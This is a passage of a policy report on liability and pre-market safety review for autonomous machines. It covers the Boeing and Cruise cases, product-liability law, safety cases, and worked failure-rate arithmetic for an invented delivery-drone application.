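O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he lacked the authority to refuse (Insurance Journal, 2026). The appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear it in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing therefore has no conviction from this case. Civil claims are separate, and Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*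 reports one award to the family of an Ethiopian Airlines passenger.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side impact, which triggered a programmed response to pull out of traffic. The taxi drove about 20 feet toward the kerb, at up to about 7 mph, with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

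Pulling over makes sense after many minor collisions, and a test of ordinary driving would rarely reveal the cases where it doesn't. When Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, it estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver, and at those rates they had a 61% to 95% chance of covering that distance without such a crash. Testers could have staged the situation with a dummy.

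Cruise's failure to mention the dragging is harder to excuse. Its staff knew about it when they met regulators the following day. California's DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that the company had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection may have prevented regulators from seeing all of it. Cruise's representatives didn't mention the dragging aloud, and the company left it out of written crash reports to NHTSA. The dragging was the most important fact, and Cruise should have told regulators about it even if the video had played perfectly.

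| Authority | Action against Cruise |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended its driverless permits in October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Imposed a $112,500 penalty in June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Agreed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports |
| US Justice Department | Agreed a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, with prosecution deferred, after Cruise admitted filing a false report |

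The financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, which is little for a company the size of General Motors. Losing the permits was far more serious because it ended Cruise's driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### When approval is a defence

In US courts, complying with a safety regulation counts in a manufacturer's favour, but a jury can usually still find the product's design defective. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, treats such regulations as a minimum. According to Leloudas and Bulut's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Strict Product Liability in the UK*, most US states judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented enough harm to justify its cost. The tanker's version of MCAS would be useful evidence of such an alternative.

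Federal approval can protect a manufacturer from some lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval for medical devices blocks many claims under state law. FAA approval gives weaker protection. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a type certificate alone does not block a design-defect claim.

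Texas, where Amazon's drones hit a cable and an apartment building, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if it complied with the relevant federal safety standard or approval process. An injured person can overcome this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or, in some circumstances, that the manufacturer withheld important information. It is unclear whether an FAA exemption like the MK30's would qualify for the presumption.

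The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent, and it expressly covers software. According to Leloudas and Bulut, it also covers updates that the manufacturer supplies or authorises, and harm caused by a missing safety update. The manufacturer of a drone that crashed after a faulty update could therefore be liable even if the drone was safe when sold.

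The Directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. These presumptions can help injured people when only the manufacturer has the flight logs and training data, but the manufacturer can try to rebut them.

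A manufacturer has a defence against liability for a hidden defect if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover it. What the manufacturer itself knew makes no difference. A drone manufacturer that never tested for overhead cables could hardly use this defence, because such a test requires no new scientific or technical knowledge. Leloudas and Bulut are less sure how courts will apply the defence to software that continues to learn after sale.

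In Britain, the owner of a drone is strictly liable for damage it causes on the ground under the Civil Aviation Act 1982, so a victim need not prove negligence. If the owner leases the drone to an operator without a crew for more than 14 days, the operator is liable instead. Claims against the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 are less certain. Courts have not decided whether software supplied separately is a "product" under that Act, which generally covers only defects that existed when the product was supplied. If a manufacturer's later update brought down an operator's drone, the operator might have to pay the victim and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

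### Whether compliance is enough

The law mostly decides who pays after an accident. It doesn't settle what engineers ought to do beforehand.

Some people argue that a developer who meets the rules has done enough. A regulator has public authority to decide how much risk society should accept, and can weigh the risk to people under a flight path against the benefits of delivery. A company lacks that authority and is not neutral about its own product. Common rules also stop a careful manufacturer from losing business to a careless one. Engineers can always think of another test, so a duty to examine everything would keep every machine off the market.

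This argument is strongest when the regulator has considered the specific danger. If the FAA knew that a drone sometimes missed cables and allowed it to fly only where there were none, the manufacturer could reasonably rely on that decision. But the FAA can't have meaningfully accepted a risk if the manufacturer withheld the evidence of it. The 2019 review panel similarly warned that, in complex aircraft, compliance "does not necessarily ensure safety".

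The opposing view is that a manufacturer's superior knowledge gives it a duty to investigate, tell the regulator and, if necessary, wait. The manufacturer knows where its data are limited and can usually run another test more cheaply than anyone else. People on the ground have neither advantage, and most never agreed to the flights. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics similarly requires engineers to put public safety first.

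The duty to disclose needs limits. If manufacturers had to report every doubt, regulators would receive thousands of vague warnings and might miss the serious ones. Delaying a machine can also lead to more deaths if it is safer than what it replaces, as Waymo's cars appear to be.

### A suspected weakness

Suppose a delivery drone has passed its approval tests, which included no overhead cables. Before launch, an engineer notices that its detector briefly lost a cable against a bright sky in two old video clips. She thinks there is a 20% chance that this is a real weakness, in which case the drone would hit one in ten of the cables it passes in that light. The company plans 1,000 flights a day, two of which will climb past a cable in that light.

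If the weakness is real, the company can expect a collision every five days. Allowing for the 80% chance that it isn't, the expected rate is one every 25 days.

The engineer could string up a cable and fly the drone past it 29 times in bright light. A drone with the weakness would have a 95% chance of hitting the cable at least once. If the drone never hit it, the probability that the weakness was real would fall from 20% to about 1%, and the expected collision rate would fall to one in about 430 days. A two-day test would delay about 2,000 deliveries.

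The regulator knew that approved drones might have undiscovered weaknesses, and it accepted the average risk of drones with clean test records. That doesn't show that compliance is enough here, because the engineer now has evidence that this drone may be worse than average. A company that launched without testing would be relying on an approval that the regulator might not have given if it had seen the clips.

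The duty to investigate works much better here because the suspicion is specific, the possible harm is serious and the test is cheap. The company should run the test before launch. If it couldn't do so quickly, it should tell the regulator what the engineer saw and how uncertain she is, and avoid routes with overhead cables in the meantime. It would need to delay the whole service only if it had no reliable way to avoid the cables.

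The answer changes if the engineer is merely uneasy about "unusual light". No test would settle that doubt, and the company can't reasonably wait until she feels comfortable. It could ask her to describe a scene that worries her, then search for failures in a simulator and start with a small service in ordinary light. If these steps revealed no failures, launching would be reasonable even though the drone might still have a weakness.

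By this standard, Boeing should have tested MCAS with a false sensor reading. Its employees had asked specific questions, the possible result was the loss of an airliner, and the company already had the simulator. Cruise clearly had a duty to tell regulators about the dragging after its crash. Its duty before the crash is less clear, because it depends on whether engineers had reason to suspect that the car could misidentify the type of collision.

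A duty that begins only when somebody becomes suspicious would also give companies a reason not to look for defects. Boeing's written record of the ten-second response became evidence against the company, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that engineers should write less down. The EU's defence for undiscoverable defects removes part of this incentive, because a manufacturer doesn't qualify for it merely by skipping an obvious test.

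## What a pre-market review should require

A duty to investigate that begins when an engineer becomes suspicious does nothing about weaknesses that nobody suspects. A regulator can fill this gap by making every applicant look for weaknesses before sale, whether or not anyone is worried. For delivery drones, such a review would have seven requirements:

1. evidence that the test profile matches the deployment profile
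2. a failure rate for each important condition
3. an independent search for failures
4. a record of takeovers, near misses and known anomalies
5. tests of every safeguard, including emergency equipment
6. evidence for the software version on sale, with rules for retesting after updates
7. a safety case that states what nobody has examined

Standards bodies, safety researchers, regulators and accident investigators have each proposed something like one or more of these seven requirements. This report combines them, but no authority yet requires all seven for a delivery drone.

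The closest existing model is UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it also covers lightweight uncrewed aircraft. The standard lists the topics a developer must address in a safety case, but it sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. A regulator could use it to decide what to ask but would still have to set its own criteria for acceptable answers.

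### Failure rates for the conditions that matter

The applicant should list the conditions the drone will meet, how often each occurred in testing and will occur in service, and the sources for these figures. The FAA already asks for representative test routes, but a reviewer can't check that they are representative without such a list. Compiling the list would cost little for weather and population, because good records exist, but more for overhead cables, which somebody may have to survey street by street.

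The applicant should then report a separate failure rate for each important condition. *CUBICS* (2026) does this for learned components, estimating a failure probability for each situation instead of a single overall figure. Reporting separate rates need not require more test flights. A company that makes 3,000 test flights without a failure can show with 95% confidence that its drone fails on fewer than one flight in 1,000, in the mix of conditions it tested. If it divides the same 3,000 flights equally among ten conditions, it can also show that the drone fails on fewer than about one flight in 100 in each of them. The extra work is mostly waiting for conditions such as rain, or travelling to find them.

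Regulators need a risk limit for each important condition as well as for the whole service. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that under UL 4600, acceptable risk means the total risk of the product, and whoever creates the safety case defines "safe". A developer could therefore argue that a drone is acceptably safe even if it crashes nearly every time it encounters a rare condition. That might be tolerable for hail over a lake, but not for a child in the landing area.

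### Searches and records

A developer's own tests tend to cover the dangers that the developer has thought of, so somebody else should search for failures too. UL 4600 has moved in this direction since its second edition, which requires the independent assessor to examine the technical substance of a safety case as well as its form, according to *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)*. But the assessor may work for the same company, if they are independent of the development team. A regulator could reasonably require outsiders to do the search. They would need the compiled software, a simulator, and permission to repeat the worst simulated failures with a real drone. This is probably the most expensive requirement for a small company, because a realistic simulator takes a long time to build, but several companies could share one.

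The record of takeovers and near misses costs less because the drone already produces most of the data. Salako and Muhammad say a useful log for a car's safety monitor would contain the software version, the sensor data behind each decision, and labels for the conditions. An analyst then has to judge whether each decision was right. If the monitor let the car continue, what happened next usually shows whether that was right. If it braked, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so the analyst has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't. Another proposal, by Or, would also record the action the machine proposed, the limits in force and the fallback it used.

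Such detailed logging is feasible. Salako and Muhammad cite a US field trial of connected vehicles that recorded vehicle and sensor data ten times a second, along with video, which analysts later labelled with the weather, lighting and type of road. But they acknowledge that full logging may not always be practical.

The record should also include any unexplained readings and any defects that engineers decided not to fix. The House staff who investigated the 737 MAX also wanted disclosure rules. A company might respond to such a requirement by writing less down, so a regulator should ask more questions when a long test programme produces an empty list.

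### Testing the safeguards

Under the FAA's criteria for the MK27-2, a drone can be approved even if its parachute has never been opened. A review should require the applicant to open the parachute at the lowest height at which the applicant claims it helps. Thirty openings without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the parachute fails less than about 10% of the time, and 300 would lower that limit to about 1%. For most of these trials, testers could drop a weighted frame instead of a complete drone.

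The review should also require tests of how safeguards respond to false sensor data. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not include such data. Testing with false data costs little in a simulator, but fixing a monitor that relies on the same sensor as the main controller might require redesigning the drone.

The pilot is a safeguard too, but UL 4600 excludes the effectiveness of human supervision from its scope (UL, 2023). If a vehicle is designed to give its driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control, the standard covers whether the driver gets ten seconds but not whether ten seconds is enough. Regulators of semi-autonomous drones would therefore need their own test. They could stage emergencies at unannounced times while a pilot supervises the largest permitted fleet, and count how many the pilot misses.

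### One version at a time

The applicant should say which software version flew each test hour. Zhao and colleagues' calculations, in which a 1% doubt about an update called for a lot of extra driving, show why old hours can't simply carry over. But repeating the whole programme after every update would be wasteful. A workable set of retest rules, which is again a synthesis, might be:

- After any update, replay every known failure and repeat the simulated search.
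- If the update changes a function, also fly the real drone in each condition that could affect that function.
- If it changes a sensor or retrains a learned component, restart the count of clean flights for every condition in which the drone relies on it.

The last rule could be expensive. At 300 flights of 20 minutes for each condition, an update that affects five conditions would need 500 hours of flying. Companies would respond by combining updates, which could delay safety fixes. A regulator could let an urgent fix go out sooner if the operator flew only in the easiest conditions until the company finished the retests.

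### Stating what nobody has examined

Safety cases usually explain why a machine is safe, but a reviewer looking for hidden weaknesses also needs to know which conditions the evidence doesn't cover. UL 4600 partly addresses this by requiring a developer who excludes a condition to argue that the exclusion doesn't itself create an unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle that isn't approved for snow. Its safety case must still cover unforecast snow, for instance by showing that the vehicle can stop in its lane and that such snow is rare enough for these stops to be acceptable.

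A regulator could extend this rule to conditions that the developer has neither excluded nor examined. The developer would list them and say why it believes each is harmless, rare or easy to avoid. A developer often knows that it has never flown its drones in smoke or sent two of them to the same emergency landing site, and writing this down takes almost no effort. The list would still omit dangers that the developer has never thought of.

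*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes a method for finding more of these gaps. Developers look for challenges to each claim about a hazard before adding the next. An independent review follows, and a final stage deals with later changes to the system or its use. Hawkins distinguishes evidence that a claim is false from evidence that the argument for it is weak. Suppose a company claims that its drone avoids overhead cables. A past collision with a cable would contradict the claim. If every cable in the tests was two centimetres thick, the claim could still be true, but the company would have no evidence about thinner ones.

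### What went wrong with the Nimrod

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, later described the aircraft's safety case in a lecture, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He said the original manufacturers took four years to write it. The crews and engineers who used the aircraft took no part, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed off the safety case during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

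The inquiry's report put the cost at more than £400,000. In a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, it also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record had made people less likely to look for weaknesses, which is also the main danger of approving drones by failure rate.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised safety cases more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Hawkins summarises her main concern as confirmation bias, meaning that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore contrary evidence. Leveson also objects to safety cases that companies write only after they have finished the design, when it is too late to change much.

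In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem but argues that a capable regulator can counter it by challenging the safety case rigorously. He adds that detailed rules have a similar weakness, since they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. He also disputes Leveson's statement that offshore oil production had much higher accident rates under safety cases, saying she gave no source for it. Wilkinson helped design Australia's offshore safety regulator, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his point about the missing source is fair.

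Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" so that their authors would stop assuming the equipment was safe. He wanted them to be short and written in-house with help from the people who operate the equipment.

There is little evidence to settle the argument. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They note that the main study of their effectiveness relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which people reported their own experience. Their conclusion is notable because much of the method originated at their own university, York. They add that few safety methods have better evidence, and that the useful comparison is with alternatives such as detailed technical standards.

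The objection therefore holds against any review that relies mainly on a safety case. It is much weaker when outsiders search for failures and the regulator sees the raw record of takeovers, because the company must then account for evidence it did not choose.

### An invented application

Suppose a company applies to sell a delivery drone that has flown 1,000 hours, or 3,000 flights of 20 minutes, without a failure. An operator plans 500 flights a day over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, in all weather, day and night, with one pilot for every ten drones. By the rule of three, the record supports an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 1,000 flights, which for this service would mean one failure every two days.

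The reviewer first asks which software the drone was running during those hours. Four hundred of them came before an update that changed how the drone measures its height. Those older hours are still evidence about the motors and the frame, but only the other 600 hours, or 1,800 flights, are evidence about the whole drone. The limit therefore rises to one failure in 600 flights.

The reviewer then asks for the test and deployment profiles.

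| Condition | Test flights | Planned flights a day | Failures a day that the tests cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight, no cable nearby | 1,650 | 300 | About 0.5 |
| Rain, no cable nearby | 120 | 75 | About 2 |
| Dry night, no cable nearby | 30 | 100 | About 10 |
| Cable within 10 metres of the delivery point | 0 | 25 | Up to 25 |

The last column applies the 95% limit to each condition separately. The drone may be excellent at night, but 30 flights are far too few to show it.

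An outside team searches for failures in a simulator and finds that the drone sometimes climbs into thin cables. The team strings up a real cable, and the drone hits it on three of 20 flights. At that rate, there would be nearly four collisions a day in service. Twenty flights give only a rough estimate, but even a rate ten times lower would be unacceptable.

Next, the reviewer asks for the records of pilot takeovers. Test pilots took control 22 times in the 600 hours. Engineers replay the logs and find that six of these flights would otherwise have ended in a collision, all in gusts beside tall buildings. Without a pilot, the drone would have failed about once in 100 hours. Each test pilot watched only one drone. If a pilot watching ten drones missed one emergency in five, the planned service would have a crash about every three days.

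The parachute has never opened in flight, so the company tests it 30 times. It opens every time, but the drone falls 30 metres before it slows down. The parachute therefore does not protect people near a delivery point, where the drone flies below 30 metres.

Finally, the company lists what it has not examined: smoke, snow, and several drones diverting to one landing site. The operator can give each drone its own site. It can also cancel flights when snow is forecast or there is smoke in the area, but the company still has to show that a drone caught in either can land safely.

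The reviewer should refuse the application as submitted. If every failure were a loss of control and a falling drone were as dangerous as in the earlier formula, the service would cause about 1.5 deaths a year at the limit of one failure in 200 hours. The true figure is probably much lower, but the company has not shown this.

A small service could still go ahead. The reviewer could approve 1,000 hours of flying in dry daylight, over land with 50 people per square kilometre, away from tall buildings, and with one pilot for every two drones. On the same assumptions, the chance of a death during those hours would be at most about one in 700. Deliveries would go only to places already inspected for cables. A map might not be good enough, because if it missed 2% of the cables, the full service would still encounter an unmapped cable every other day and hit one about every two weeks.

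These limits work because the operator can recognise each dangerous condition before take-off. If the record had included a motor shutdown that nobody could explain, the right decision would have been to refuse approval, because no limit on weather or routes protects people from a failure whose trigger is unknown.

### Releasing the drone in stages

Even a thorough review can be wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and argue that risk estimates should include the chance that the assessment itself was mistaken. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in every 100 flights. A passenger on a new model would then face about a one in 1,000 risk of an accident on each flight, nearly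 all of it from the chance that the model is one of the unsafe 10%.

Safe operation reduces this risk quickly at first. In Strigini's example, a bad model has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 flights without an accident. If a new model completes them, the chance that it is bad falls from 10% to about 0.07%, and the risk on the next flight falls to about one in 140,000. It therefore makes sense to make the early flights where an accident would do the least harm.

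*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes releasing a service in stages. The operator keeps the risk acceptable at each stage and uses the record of safe operation to justify a larger next stage. The rule of three gives a rough guide to how fast the service can grow. If there have been no serious events so far and the next stage doubles the total hours, up to three serious events could plausibly occur in that stage. If the next stage multiplies the total by ten, the number rises to 27, and the operator has fewer chances to stop than with slower growth.

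After 100,000 fleet hours without a serious event, the upper limit on the rate of serious events is about 3 in 100,000 hours. This limit applies only to the software version and conditions in which those hours were flown. At 500 flights a day, it would take 600 days to accumulate them. If the company updated the software every two months, each version would fly only about 10,000 hours, and the limit for the current version would be ten times higher. Hours flown over farmland are also weak evidence of safety in a suburb full of cables, so the company should start with a small number of flights in each new condition.

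The company should agree on stopping rules before the first flight, when it has less reason to explain away a bad result. For the invented drone, they might be:

- If contact with a drone ends unexpectedly, stop all departures at once.
- After a collision or a loss of control, pause all flights with that software version until investigators find the cause.
- If pilots take over more often than the review predicted, return to the previous stage.
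- If the drone meets a condition outside its approval, find out why before the next day's flights, even if nothing went wrong.

The first rule is a response to the crane collisions in Tolleson. The last resembles the safety performance indicators in UL 4600. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that developers must use these indicators to check that the safety case remains valid, and act when it doesn't. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) includes the question of whether data from service match what the developers expected. Ratiu and colleagues would also monitor the indicators themselves. For example, if a company expected five near misses a month and recorded none, it should check whether the recorder works.

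A stopping rule that permanently ends the release after one serious event would remove many good drones. A drone that averages one serious event per 100,000 hours is far better than the invented drone has been shown to be, but it still has a 63% chance of at least one event during a 100,000-hour stage. A pause lets investigators find out whether the event came from a weakness that could affect the whole fleet. If the service resumes and completes the 100,000 hours with only that one event, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious events is about one in 21,000 hours.

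### The cost of delay

Every requirement takes time, and people may die while they wait for a safer machine. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared introducing self-driving cars when they are slightly better than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. They found that introducing the cars early could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. In the long term, waiting did not save lives under any of the conditions they explored.

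This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it assumes that the cars are already safer than people, which somebody has to establish first. Part of the benefit also comes from improving the cars through early use, which a staged release still allows.

The argument is much weaker for parcels. Suppose each of the invented drone's 500 daily deliveries replaces a six-mile car trip. At the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, those trips would cause about 0.012 deaths a year, or one every 84 years. Under the earlier assumptions, a drone that crashed once in 100,000 flights over the suburb would cause about 0.009 deaths a year, so replacing the cars would save almost nobody. A year's delay would cost the company money and inconvenience its customers somewhat, but it would lead to very few deaths.

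Medical deliveries are different. If a drone that carries defibrillators could save one person a month, a six-month review would lead to six preventable deaths. In that case, a regulator should allow a small service to start earlier and complete the less urgent parts of the review while the service runs. The objection to delay is valid for machines that save many lives or replace something much more dangerous.

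### Whether small drones need all this

Many drones are too light to justify the full list. Suppose a very light drone surveys farmland with ten people per square kilometre. If it endangers one square metre when it falls and kills 1% of the people it hits, it could crash every ten hours and still cause only one death in 100 million hours, which is 100 times better than the European target. Limits on weight and location would be enough for such a drone, and a long safety case would be the kind of disproportionate paperwork that Haddon-Cave criticised.

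A drone like the MK30, which makes thousands of flights a day over towns, doesn't fit this description. It may be low-risk compared with an airliner, but the people under it never had a choice between the two. The objection is a good reason to scale the review to the drone's weight, the number of flights and the people underneath, but not to exempt drones as a class.

### Secret designs and scarce reviewers

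A review can avoid exposing companies' designs to competitors, a risk they may object to. UL 4600 does not require companies to reveal anything in the safety case to the public or to another company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard. The assessment report covers how far the developer met the requirements but leaves out the contents of the safety case.

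Secrecy is a weak objection to most disclosure. Publishing how many test flights took place in each condition would tell a competitor little about how the drone works. A regulator needs more than these counts, but it can read the file in confidence. Outsiders can also search compiled software for failures without seeing the source code, as the ACAS X researchers did. The regulator should hold back some details, such as which radio signals confuse the drone, because an attacker could use them.

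The shortage of reviewers is a harder objection to answer. If each application took one person six months and a regulator received 50 a year, it would need 25 full-time reviewers who understood flight, software and machine learning. The summary published with Daleo's *The Great Drone Debate* (2026) lists doubts about the FAA's ability to enforce its rules among the criticisms of Part 108. Wilkinson's defence of safety cases depends on a capable regulator, which makes the shortage more serious. He observes that British and Australian offshore regulators have had somewhat higher status and pay than their American counterparts, at least in the past.

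Applicants could pay for outside assessors, but an assessor who wants more work has a reason to please the company. The regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the assessor itself and collecting the fee from the applicant. It would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a poor assessment. Until it has them, it would do better to review fewer drones properly and limit the rest to small services over sparsely populated land than to accept seven sets of documents that nobody has time to challenge.
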